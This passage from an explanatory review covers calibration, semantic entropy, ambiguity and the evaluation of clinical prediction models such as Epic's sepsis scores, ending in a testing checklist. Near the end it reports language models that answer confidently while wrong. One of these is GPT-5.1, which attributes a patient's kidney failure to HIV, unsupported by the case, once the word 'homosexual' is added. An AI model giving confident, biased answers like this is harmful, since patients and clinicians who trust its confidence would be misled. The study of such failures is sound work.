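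A low AUROC is still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the model's confidence, whatever the cause. The ratio is more useful to a developer because it shows whether better confidence ratings could capture information that the current ones miss.

The method needs a choice between two options, so it doesn't suit free-form questions. An early version of Cacioli's paper applied it to them anyway, which forced the ratio close to 1 whatever the model's confidence was like. Later versions use the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

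(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (entropy of correctness).

This measure is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. Cacioli computed it for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using their average token log-probability as the confidence.

The second version reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence on TriviaQA, with a rank correlation of −1.00. The third version, of July 2026, withdrew this claim because the marker had missed correct answers inside longer sentences. After correction, the measured accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 42.7 to 56.0 percent, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second dataset, Natural Questions.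 With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six.

Other findings held after the marking was corrected. On TriviaQA, confidence removed 30 percent of the uncertainty about correctness for the base version of Llama-3 and 15 percent for Gemma-2. When the models answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 74.0 percent for Llama-3 and from 62.7 to 80.1 percent for Gemma-2. The gain was larger for Llama-3, whose confidence was more informative. In all four models, confidence was least informative about science and technology. The marking is still imperfect. A further human check found that 18.4 percent of the answers rejected by the corrected marker were right, so small differences between models are unreliable.

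An average can also hide a group of cases in which a model is dangerously overconfident. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked gpt-4.1-nano to distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from cognitive problems due to depression in invented patient descriptions. Over the 108 trials with a right answer, accuracy was 93.5 percent and average confidence was 78.4 percent, so the model was underconfident overall. The AUROC was 0.876. But in nine trials with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some conflicting signs, accuracy was 44.4 percent and average confidence was 72.8 percent. Those nine trials used only three patient descriptions, each in three wordings, and the model made only seven errors across all 108 trials, so the study is too small to establish how often this happens. It does show why a tester should look at difficult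 kinds of case separately.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how varied the meanings of a model's sampled answers are. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Sample five answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that have the same meaning. A second model treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

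Grouping answers by meaning solves the problem with "NYC" and "New York" by putting both in one group. Sampling can also reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up in the token probabilities. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a tiny model, Qwen 0.5B, was asked a multiple-choice question whose answer was B. The model wrote "D" with almost no uncertainty about the token. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, so the groups had shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy was 1.92 bits. This exceeded a set threshold, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

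Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Five wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of unanimous answers are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC for distinguishing them was only 0.58. Probes of the network's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share an error.

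Semantic entropy responds to both noise and the model's ignorance. *Semantic Energy* describes it as measuring noise but not ignorance, which doesn't fit the multiple-choice example, where only one answer was right and the spread came from what the model had failed to learn. Three invented cases show how semantic entropy responds to both.

| Question | Five sampled answers | Entropy | Source of the uncertainty |
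|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, which the model never learned | Five different guesses | 2.32 bits | Ignorance |
| Two valid answers, both of which the model learned | Three of one, two of the other | 0.97 bits | Noise |
| One right answer, about which the model learned a myth | The same wrong answer five times | 0 | Ignorance, undetected |

### Questions with several valid answers

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give a real example of the second case in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. The question is what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Dyslexia" and "anagram" are both valid answers, depending on whether the person means a learning disability or a word game. A model that alternates between them has high entropy, and a system that treats entropy as a sign of error would wrongly reject both. This uncertainty counts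 as noise because the question doesn't make clear which meaning the person had in mind. More input could remove it, as with the clinic's second X-ray, and here the model can get that input by asking.

Questions with several plausible answers are common. They make up more than half of the natural questions in AmbigQA, a dataset built to study ambiguity, and about 16 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, which was not designed to be ambiguous.

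Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, on five models. Errors became much more frequent as uncertainty rose on clear questions, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was similar at low and high uncertainty. The earlier studies they cite disagree about how serious this is. In 2025, Tomov and colleagues found that scores based on agreement between samples performed close to chance on ambiguous questions, while another group found that entropy and agreement held up better than stated confidence.

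The paper proposes training one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, then combining the two according to how ambiguous each question seems. This improved the rejection of wrong answers by more than 10 points for some scores, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 100 is ideal. The gain depends on recognising ambiguity, which is hard. On AmbigQA, each of the six scores separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of at most 0.55, while the internal activations of the model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached about 0.73.

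A more direct way to separate noise from ignorance is to write out the possible readings of a question. For "When did the series The Office end?", these include the American and the British series. Earlier methods have the model answer each reading and then compute

estimated noise = entropy of all the answers − average entropy of the answers to each reading.

When a question has two equally likely readings and a different, certain answer to each, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the correct value. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the model's ignorance can make the estimate too low or too high. If the model learned only the American date and gives it for both series, the answers agree and the estimated noise is zero, although the question is just as ambiguous. If a question has one meaning but the model guesses differently for two wordings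 of it, the formula wrongly counts the model's ignorance as noise.

Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. They generate possible readings of a question, merge those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the distinct readings. Across AmbigQA and two other benchmarks, one with questions about images and one with questions about databases, their method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best methods that use answers. It also needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, and its estimates were less correlated with estimates of ignorance. The reduction in tokens is more impressive than the accuracy, since 0.633 is still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect detection (1).

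These tests check only whether a score identifies ambiguous questions. To check whether the score is the right size, a tester would need to know how often people mean each reading of a question, which requires something like the paired labels for the clinic's scans.

### Does confidence survive rewording?

If a confidence score changes when someone rewrites the instructions, a threshold chosen with one wording may not work with another. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested this with four question-answering datasets and ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured three properties:

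- *Robustness* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence when the instructions change but the meaning of the answer stays the same.
- *Stability* is the same quantity for differently worded answers with the same meaning, under one set of instructions.
- *Sensitivity* is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

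| Method, on SciQ | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe that also reads the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Most methods easily passed the first two tests, robustness and stability, but a method that always gives the same confidence would score exactly 1 on both. Of the ten methods, the probe that reads the answer had the best AUROC and the lowest robustness.

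Low sensitivity is a more serious problem. If a model gives two different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, yet the stated percentage hardly changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues used a simulation to show that the usual measures can miss this. They gave each question its own probability of a right answer and used that probability as the confidence for every answer to it. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC 0.83, although right and wrong answers to the same question always got the same score. The probe that uses only the question has the same limit. It can help a system decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, but not which of two answers to believe.

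Sensitivity can also mislead, because it doesn't measure whether the confidence moves in the right direction. A simulated score set to 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, about as high as that of the best real methods in the table, though its stability was only 0.72. A tester with answers marked right or wrong could also check direction by computing the AUROC separately among answers to the same question.

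The rewording in this test was also mild, since the questions themselves never changed. Kale made a larger change by translating the questions and instructions into Marathi, an Indian language. Calibration stayed broadly similar to the English results, but it became much worse on 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news. For these two models, unfamiliar subject matter therefore worsened calibration more than the change of language did.

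## Assessing a model for safety-critical use

Suppose the clinic counts a needless cast as 1 unit of harm and a missed cast as 4. For a patient whose chance of needing a cast is p, putting one on does 1 − p units of harm on average, and leaving it off does 4p. Putting the cast on is less harmful when 1 − p is less than 4p, or when p is above 0.2.

### What each model costs

The clinic applies this rule to the predictions of its three models for the same 1,000 scans.

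| | Who gets a cast | Needless casts | Missed casts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Everyone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Model B | Type P | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Model C | Everyone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Model C after recalibration | Type P | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| No model, cast everyone | Everyone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| No model, cast no one | No one | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |

Models A and C save nothing, because a clinic could cast everyone without a model for the same 500. A reasonable first requirement is therefore that using a model costs less than the best policy without one. Checking this takes few labels. On 200 labelled scans, model B would save about 50 compared with casting everyone, with a standard error of about 15.

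The clinic can't rely on a miscalibrated model's own forecast of its costs. Model C's forecast is 155, but even the best possible model would cost 250 on these scans.

Models A and C fail equally badly but need different repairs. Once the clinic knows that fewer than 20 percent of the patients whose scans model C scores at 0.7 need a cast, it can stop casting them, which lowers the average cost per patient from 0.9 to 0.4 and saves 250 in total. With 20 labelled scans at 0.7, the observed frequency will be 0.2 or lower about 96 percent of the time, so the clinic will usually make the right correction.

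The kind of correction matters. Temperature scaling improves the Brier score but can't bring C's prediction of 0.7 below 0.5, so everyone would still get a cast and the cost would stay at 500. Platt scaling reduces the cost to 250.

No correction helps model A, because it gives all 1,000 scans the same number. The clinic must either cast everyone for 500 or cast no one for 2,000, so it needs a better model or a more informative input.

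### Whether one score is enough

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score penalises both faults. A single score is enough for choosing among models that nobody will change, as long as it reflects the clinic's costs. Model B has both the lowest average cost at a threshold of 0.2 and the best Brier score. But the Brier score alone is not enough when a model can be repaired, because A scores better than C even though the clinic can repair C and not A.

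A score built from the clinic's own costs doesn't solve this problem. Models A and C lead to the same decision for every patient, so any score that is decision-aligned with those costs, as Schneider and colleagues define the term, must give them the same value. Equal scores are right for the models as they are now, but they don't show that twenty labels could halve the cost of one of them.

Teams can also combine separate measures by hand, but then they have to choose the weights. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned their confidence estimators for AUROC alone, the results were often very badly calibrated. They therefore tuned for

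0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE).

By this formula, model C scores 0.80 and model A scores 0.70, which reverses their ranking by Brier score. Swapping the two weights gives A a score of 0.80 and C a score of 0.75, and nothing about broken bones determines which weights are right.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also rejected any estimator that could not reach both a sensitivity (the share of positive cases flagged) and a specificity (the share of negative cases not flagged) of at least 0.5 at its best threshold. Separate minimums suit a clinic better than a weighted sum because they don't let good calibration make up for a failure to tell patients apart. Model A would fail because it flags either everyone or no one at any threshold.

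### What could reduce the remaining cost

Model B still costs 250 per 1,000 scans, all of it due to noise. A new measurement might reduce this cost, but more training data or a specialist looking at the same images would not. For example, the second X-ray described earlier, which shows which type P bones will heal without a cast, would prevent 50 needless casts and so save 50. All 500 type P patients would need it, so it is worth taking only if it costs less than 0.1 per patient, a tenth of the cost of a needless cast.

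A similar test for type Q would prevent 50 missed casts and save 200, so it would be worth up to 0.4 per patient. Both types have the same amount of noise, but removing it is worth four times as much for type Q, so the clinic could not decide where to spend its money from an estimate of noise alone.

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice. A doctor wants to know whether a measured quantity is above the limit for starting a drug, but the limit falls inside the interval around the measurement. The doctor may then measure again or use a more accurate device. Repeating the measurement helps when the uncertainty comes from the device, but it would not help with model B, because another copy of the same X-ray would add no information.

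Model A costs 250 more than model B, and this difference is due to ignorance. A specialist who could tell the two types apart would remove it, so having one read all 1,000 scans would be worth up to 0.25 per scan. More training data would help if the network can represent the difference but has seen too few examples. If the software shrinks each image until the fracture line disappears, more images of the same size won't help, and the clinic needs higher-resolution ones. To check whether more data would help, the clinic can train the network on half the data and then on all of it. If the Brier score on held-out scans is lower with the full data, adding more will probably lower it further.

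If two bones look the same on every available test and one heals while the other doesn't, none of these measures will help. The best the clinic can do then is apply the cost rule and tell the patient the odds.

### When the patients change

We can rely on these figures only if future patients resemble the 1,000 in the test. Suppose the clinic opens a branch where only 100 of every 1,000 scans are type P, while the chance of needing a cast is still 0.9 for type P and 0.1 for type Q.

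| | Original clinic | New branch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who need a cast | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Model A's ECE | 0 | 0.32 |
| Model B's ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Model B's AUROC | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Cost with model A | 500 | 820 |
| Cost with model B | 250 | 370 |
| Cost of casting no one | 2,000 | 720 |

Model A was calibrated only because the single probability it gives every patient matched the original mix of patients. At the branch it is miscalibrated, and following it gives a worse result than putting no one in a cast. Model B stays calibrated because it gives each type of patient their true chance, which has not changed. Any calibrated model with no grouping loss will stay calibrated when only the mix of patients changes.

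Model B's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.74 even though all its probabilities are still right. Most of the branch's patients are now type Q, including half of those who need a cast, and the model can't rank type Q patients against each other. A lower AUROC at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model has got worse.

Recalibration could correct model B after some other changes, but not all. If a new treatment meant that half of the type P bones that now need a cast could heal without one, the true chance that a type P bone needs a cast would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. The model would still predict 0.9, but recalibration would correct this because the model would still rank type P above type Q. If a new scanner blurred the images so that both types looked alike, the model could no longer rank them, and recalibration could not restore the ranking.

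Recalibration on one group of patients may also fail to help with another. Harris and colleagues wrote their guide for photoplethysmography, which smartwatches use to measure blood flow by shining light on the skin. They summarise experiments in which networks estimated blood pressure from these signals. When the test patients had also contributed training data, recalibration made the stated uncertainties more reliable for some models and by some measures. For patients who were not in the training data, reliability was worst and recalibration did not generally improve it. This is a serious limitation because most people who buy a watch will not have contributed to its training data.

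*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies reported validation on outside data. Many of the studies relied on the same few public databases, so their results are not fully independent.

### A sepsis model in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, and it was poorly calibrated. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent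 of sepsis cases. About 12 percent of patients with alerts had sepsis, less than twice the overall rate.

The University of Michigan team disagreed with Epic's own results partly over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can be much more informative about which patients will later have a sepsis code on their bill than about which patients are about to become ill.

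The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have contributed to its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order gives that doctor little new information. The Michigan team found that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7 percent) were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. For a safety tool, informativeness should be judged by what the predictions add to what the staff already know.

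Recalibration could not have fixed the model, because its AUROC was 0.63. Epic released a new model in 2022 and let each hospital adjust it to local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new model did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

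| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC of new model | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Different thresholds don't prove miscalibration, because even a calibrated model would need them for hospitals with different patients. But the scores aren't reliable as percentages. At Emory, only 25 percent of the patients who reached a score of 37 had sepsis, and at each of the other three sites the share was also below the site's own threshold.

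The differences in AUROC have several possible causes. Wong and colleagues point out that the model did best where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, since sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. The mix of patients alone can also change the AUROC, as it did for model B at the branch.

The AUROC for Michigan also leaves out 30 percent of the sepsis cases there, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. These patients had no reliable prediction before they became ill. A hospital should therefore report how many cases its evaluation leaves out, because staff will still have to treat those patients.

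Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the result also depends on whether the tester counts each patient or each prediction as one case. They tested the new model, which produces a score every 15 minutes, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals without local adjustment, and analysed the data both ways.

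| | One score per stay | Repeated scores during the stay |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The first analysis uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this inflates the AUROC. The analysis ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off before those eight hours. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so they had fewer chances to get a high score.

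The second analysis tests, for each hour of the stay, whether the recent scores predict sepsis in the next eight hours. This is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first one. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

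Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores and found much higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference, and the method probably does too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each hour and averaged the results. Most sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of arrival, and an hour-by-hour comparison leaves out the model's ability to rank new arrivals as higher risk than other patients. But even in the more favourable study, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next four hours.

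A model already in use can also affect the diagnoses it is tested against. The usual research definition of sepsis requires orders for antibiotics and for a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then help confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, though all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the new model while its scores were hidden from staff. The clinic could do the same for a few months before its doctors see any predictions.

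### Groups the average hides

The Boston results also differ by age, with an AUROC of 0.86 for all patients but only 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. Sepsis was ten times as common in this group as among patients under 34, so some of the overall AUROC comes from telling old patients from young ones, which a doctor can do without a model.

An alert may also indicate a different risk of sepsis at different ages. Among patients who reached the threshold of 25, about 23 percent of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14 percent of those over 69. The evidence for this difference is weak, however, because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis.

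Testers should define such groups by things the clinic knows at the time of the prediction, such as a patient's age or the model's answer. Harris and colleagues recommend checking reliability separately for each class. In the experiments on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, recalibrated models were reliable overall but not within each class, and favoured the more common class. But if "class" means the true outcome, even model B would fail this check, because its average prediction for the patients who turn out to need a cast is 0.82, while the frequency in that group is 1 by definition.

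Personal details irrelevant to the diagnosis can affect a language model's output. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams. They then added one sentence to each question, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic." They sampled ten answers per question and treated agreement among the answers as the model's confidence. The table shows, in percentage points, how the sentence about a homosexual patient changed the results for five of the models.

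| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.2 | −3.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.9 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The ECE rose by the same amount in the first four models. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in the two largest of these and stayed about the same or improved slightly in the two smaller ones. A hospital would have needed both metrics to detect the worse calibration in the smaller models and the additional loss of ranking in the larger ones.

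The size of the effect depends on the wording. Part of it comes from adding any sentence at all, since "heterosexual" also lowered OpenBioLLM's accuracy, by 2.7 points. When Testoni and Calixto used a more natural wording, with the detail in the opening description of the patient, the drop for "homosexual" shrank from 7.2 points to 3.5, and the drop for "heterosexual" was 2.0. The gap between the two descriptions fell from 4.5 points to 1.5.

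A drop in accuracy is more dangerous when confidence doesn't drop with it. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped by 3.1 points while its average confidence dropped by only 0.1. In one open-ended question, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. After the researchers added the word "homosexual", it attributed the failure to HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence remained high. A system that refers only low-confidence answers to a doctor would not have referred this one.

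Deleting personal details from the record is not a reliable solution, because they are sometimes medically relevant and a model may infer them from other information. Testoni and Calixto recommend testing models on pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail. These tests don't need new patients, so even a small clinic can run them.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

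TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist by Collins, Moons and colleagues for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, covers the first two properties. Researchers using it should report how they measured performance (for example, discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness), any recalibration, and results for important groups of patients. It doesn't require them to separate noise from ignorance and, as a reporting standard, sets no minimum performance. Wong and colleagues followed it, but their main tables give only discrimination and alert rates, and the calibration plots are in a supplement.

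The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how it was measured, and another article requires them to include performance for particular groups where appropriate. These provisions don't mention calibration, discrimination or epistemic uncertainty. If providers reported only the share of right answers at a threshold of 0.5, they would declare 50 percent for both model A and model C, and a buyer could not tell which was worth repairing.

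The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to the FDA's summary, the draft recommends what manufacturers should document when they apply to sell such a device and how they should manage it from design to maintenance. The summary mentions no particular measure of uncertainty. The FDA has since put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, the lower of its two priority levels.

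The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could suit a model that needs recalibration at each hospital, as long as it specifies which data the manufacturer will use and which results would stop the change.

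Of these documents, the photoplethysmography guide covers uncertainty in the most detail. Harris and colleagues warn that uncertainties can be well calibrated overall but too large to be useful, so they want testers to check sharpness too. They generally prefer methods that model both noise and ignorance, because these appeared to give more reliable uncertainties overall. But they note that popular methods' estimates of the two are strongly correlated, and they recommend no test of whether a method has separated them correctly.

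The guide also has a gap on discrimination. Its summary lists six measures for classifiers, five of which assess calibration or something close to it. The sixth, log loss, rewards a model for telling cases apart, but the list has no ranking measure such as AUROC. The guide also states that no good measure exists for the reliability of a single prediction, although that matters most to a patient.

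A clinic could therefore follow all of this guidance and still not know whether to adjust its model or replace it. It has to write its own criteria, preferably before it sees the results.

### A checklist

The clinic should test calibration before informativeness, because step 3 uses the Brier score after recalibration. On the original 1,000 scans, model A fails steps 1 and 3, model C fails steps 1 and 2, and model B passes all three.

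| Step | Measure | Data needed | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Average cost at the clinic's own threshold, compared with the best policy without a model | About 200 labelled local scans; more if the expected saving is small | No clear saving | Use steps 2 and 3 to find the fault |
| 2. Calibration | Reliability diagram, with most attention to predictions near the threshold | One label per scan, with separate scans for recalibration and testing | Gaps larger than chance would produce | Recalibrate, then repeat step 1 |
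| 3. Informativeness | AUROC, Brier score after recalibration, and the decision-tree test for grouping loss | One label per scan, plus the inputs | A Brier score no better than that of the base rate, or different frequencies among scans with the same prediction | A new model or new inputs |
| 4. Noise and ignorance | Squared error measured from pairs of labels, compared with the model's stated ignorance | Two independent labels per scan, at least 100 scans per group | Measured error that doesn't match the stated ignorance | Don't rely on the stated ignorance; where measured error is high, try more data, a better model or a specialist; where noise is costly, try a new measurement |
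| 5. Groups of patients | Steps 1 to 3 within each group, and pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail | Enough labelled cases in each group, including enough with the event | A saving that disappears in one group, or answers that change with the irrelevant detail | Recalibrate for the group if the ranking is sound; otherwise retrain with more of its cases, and don't use the model there until it passes |
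| 6. New sites and later years | Steps 1 to 3 again, at first with the predictions hidden from staff | Recent labelled scans from each site | A cost above that of the best policy without a model, or new calibration gaps | Recalibrate if the ranking is sound; otherwise withdraw the model and replace it |
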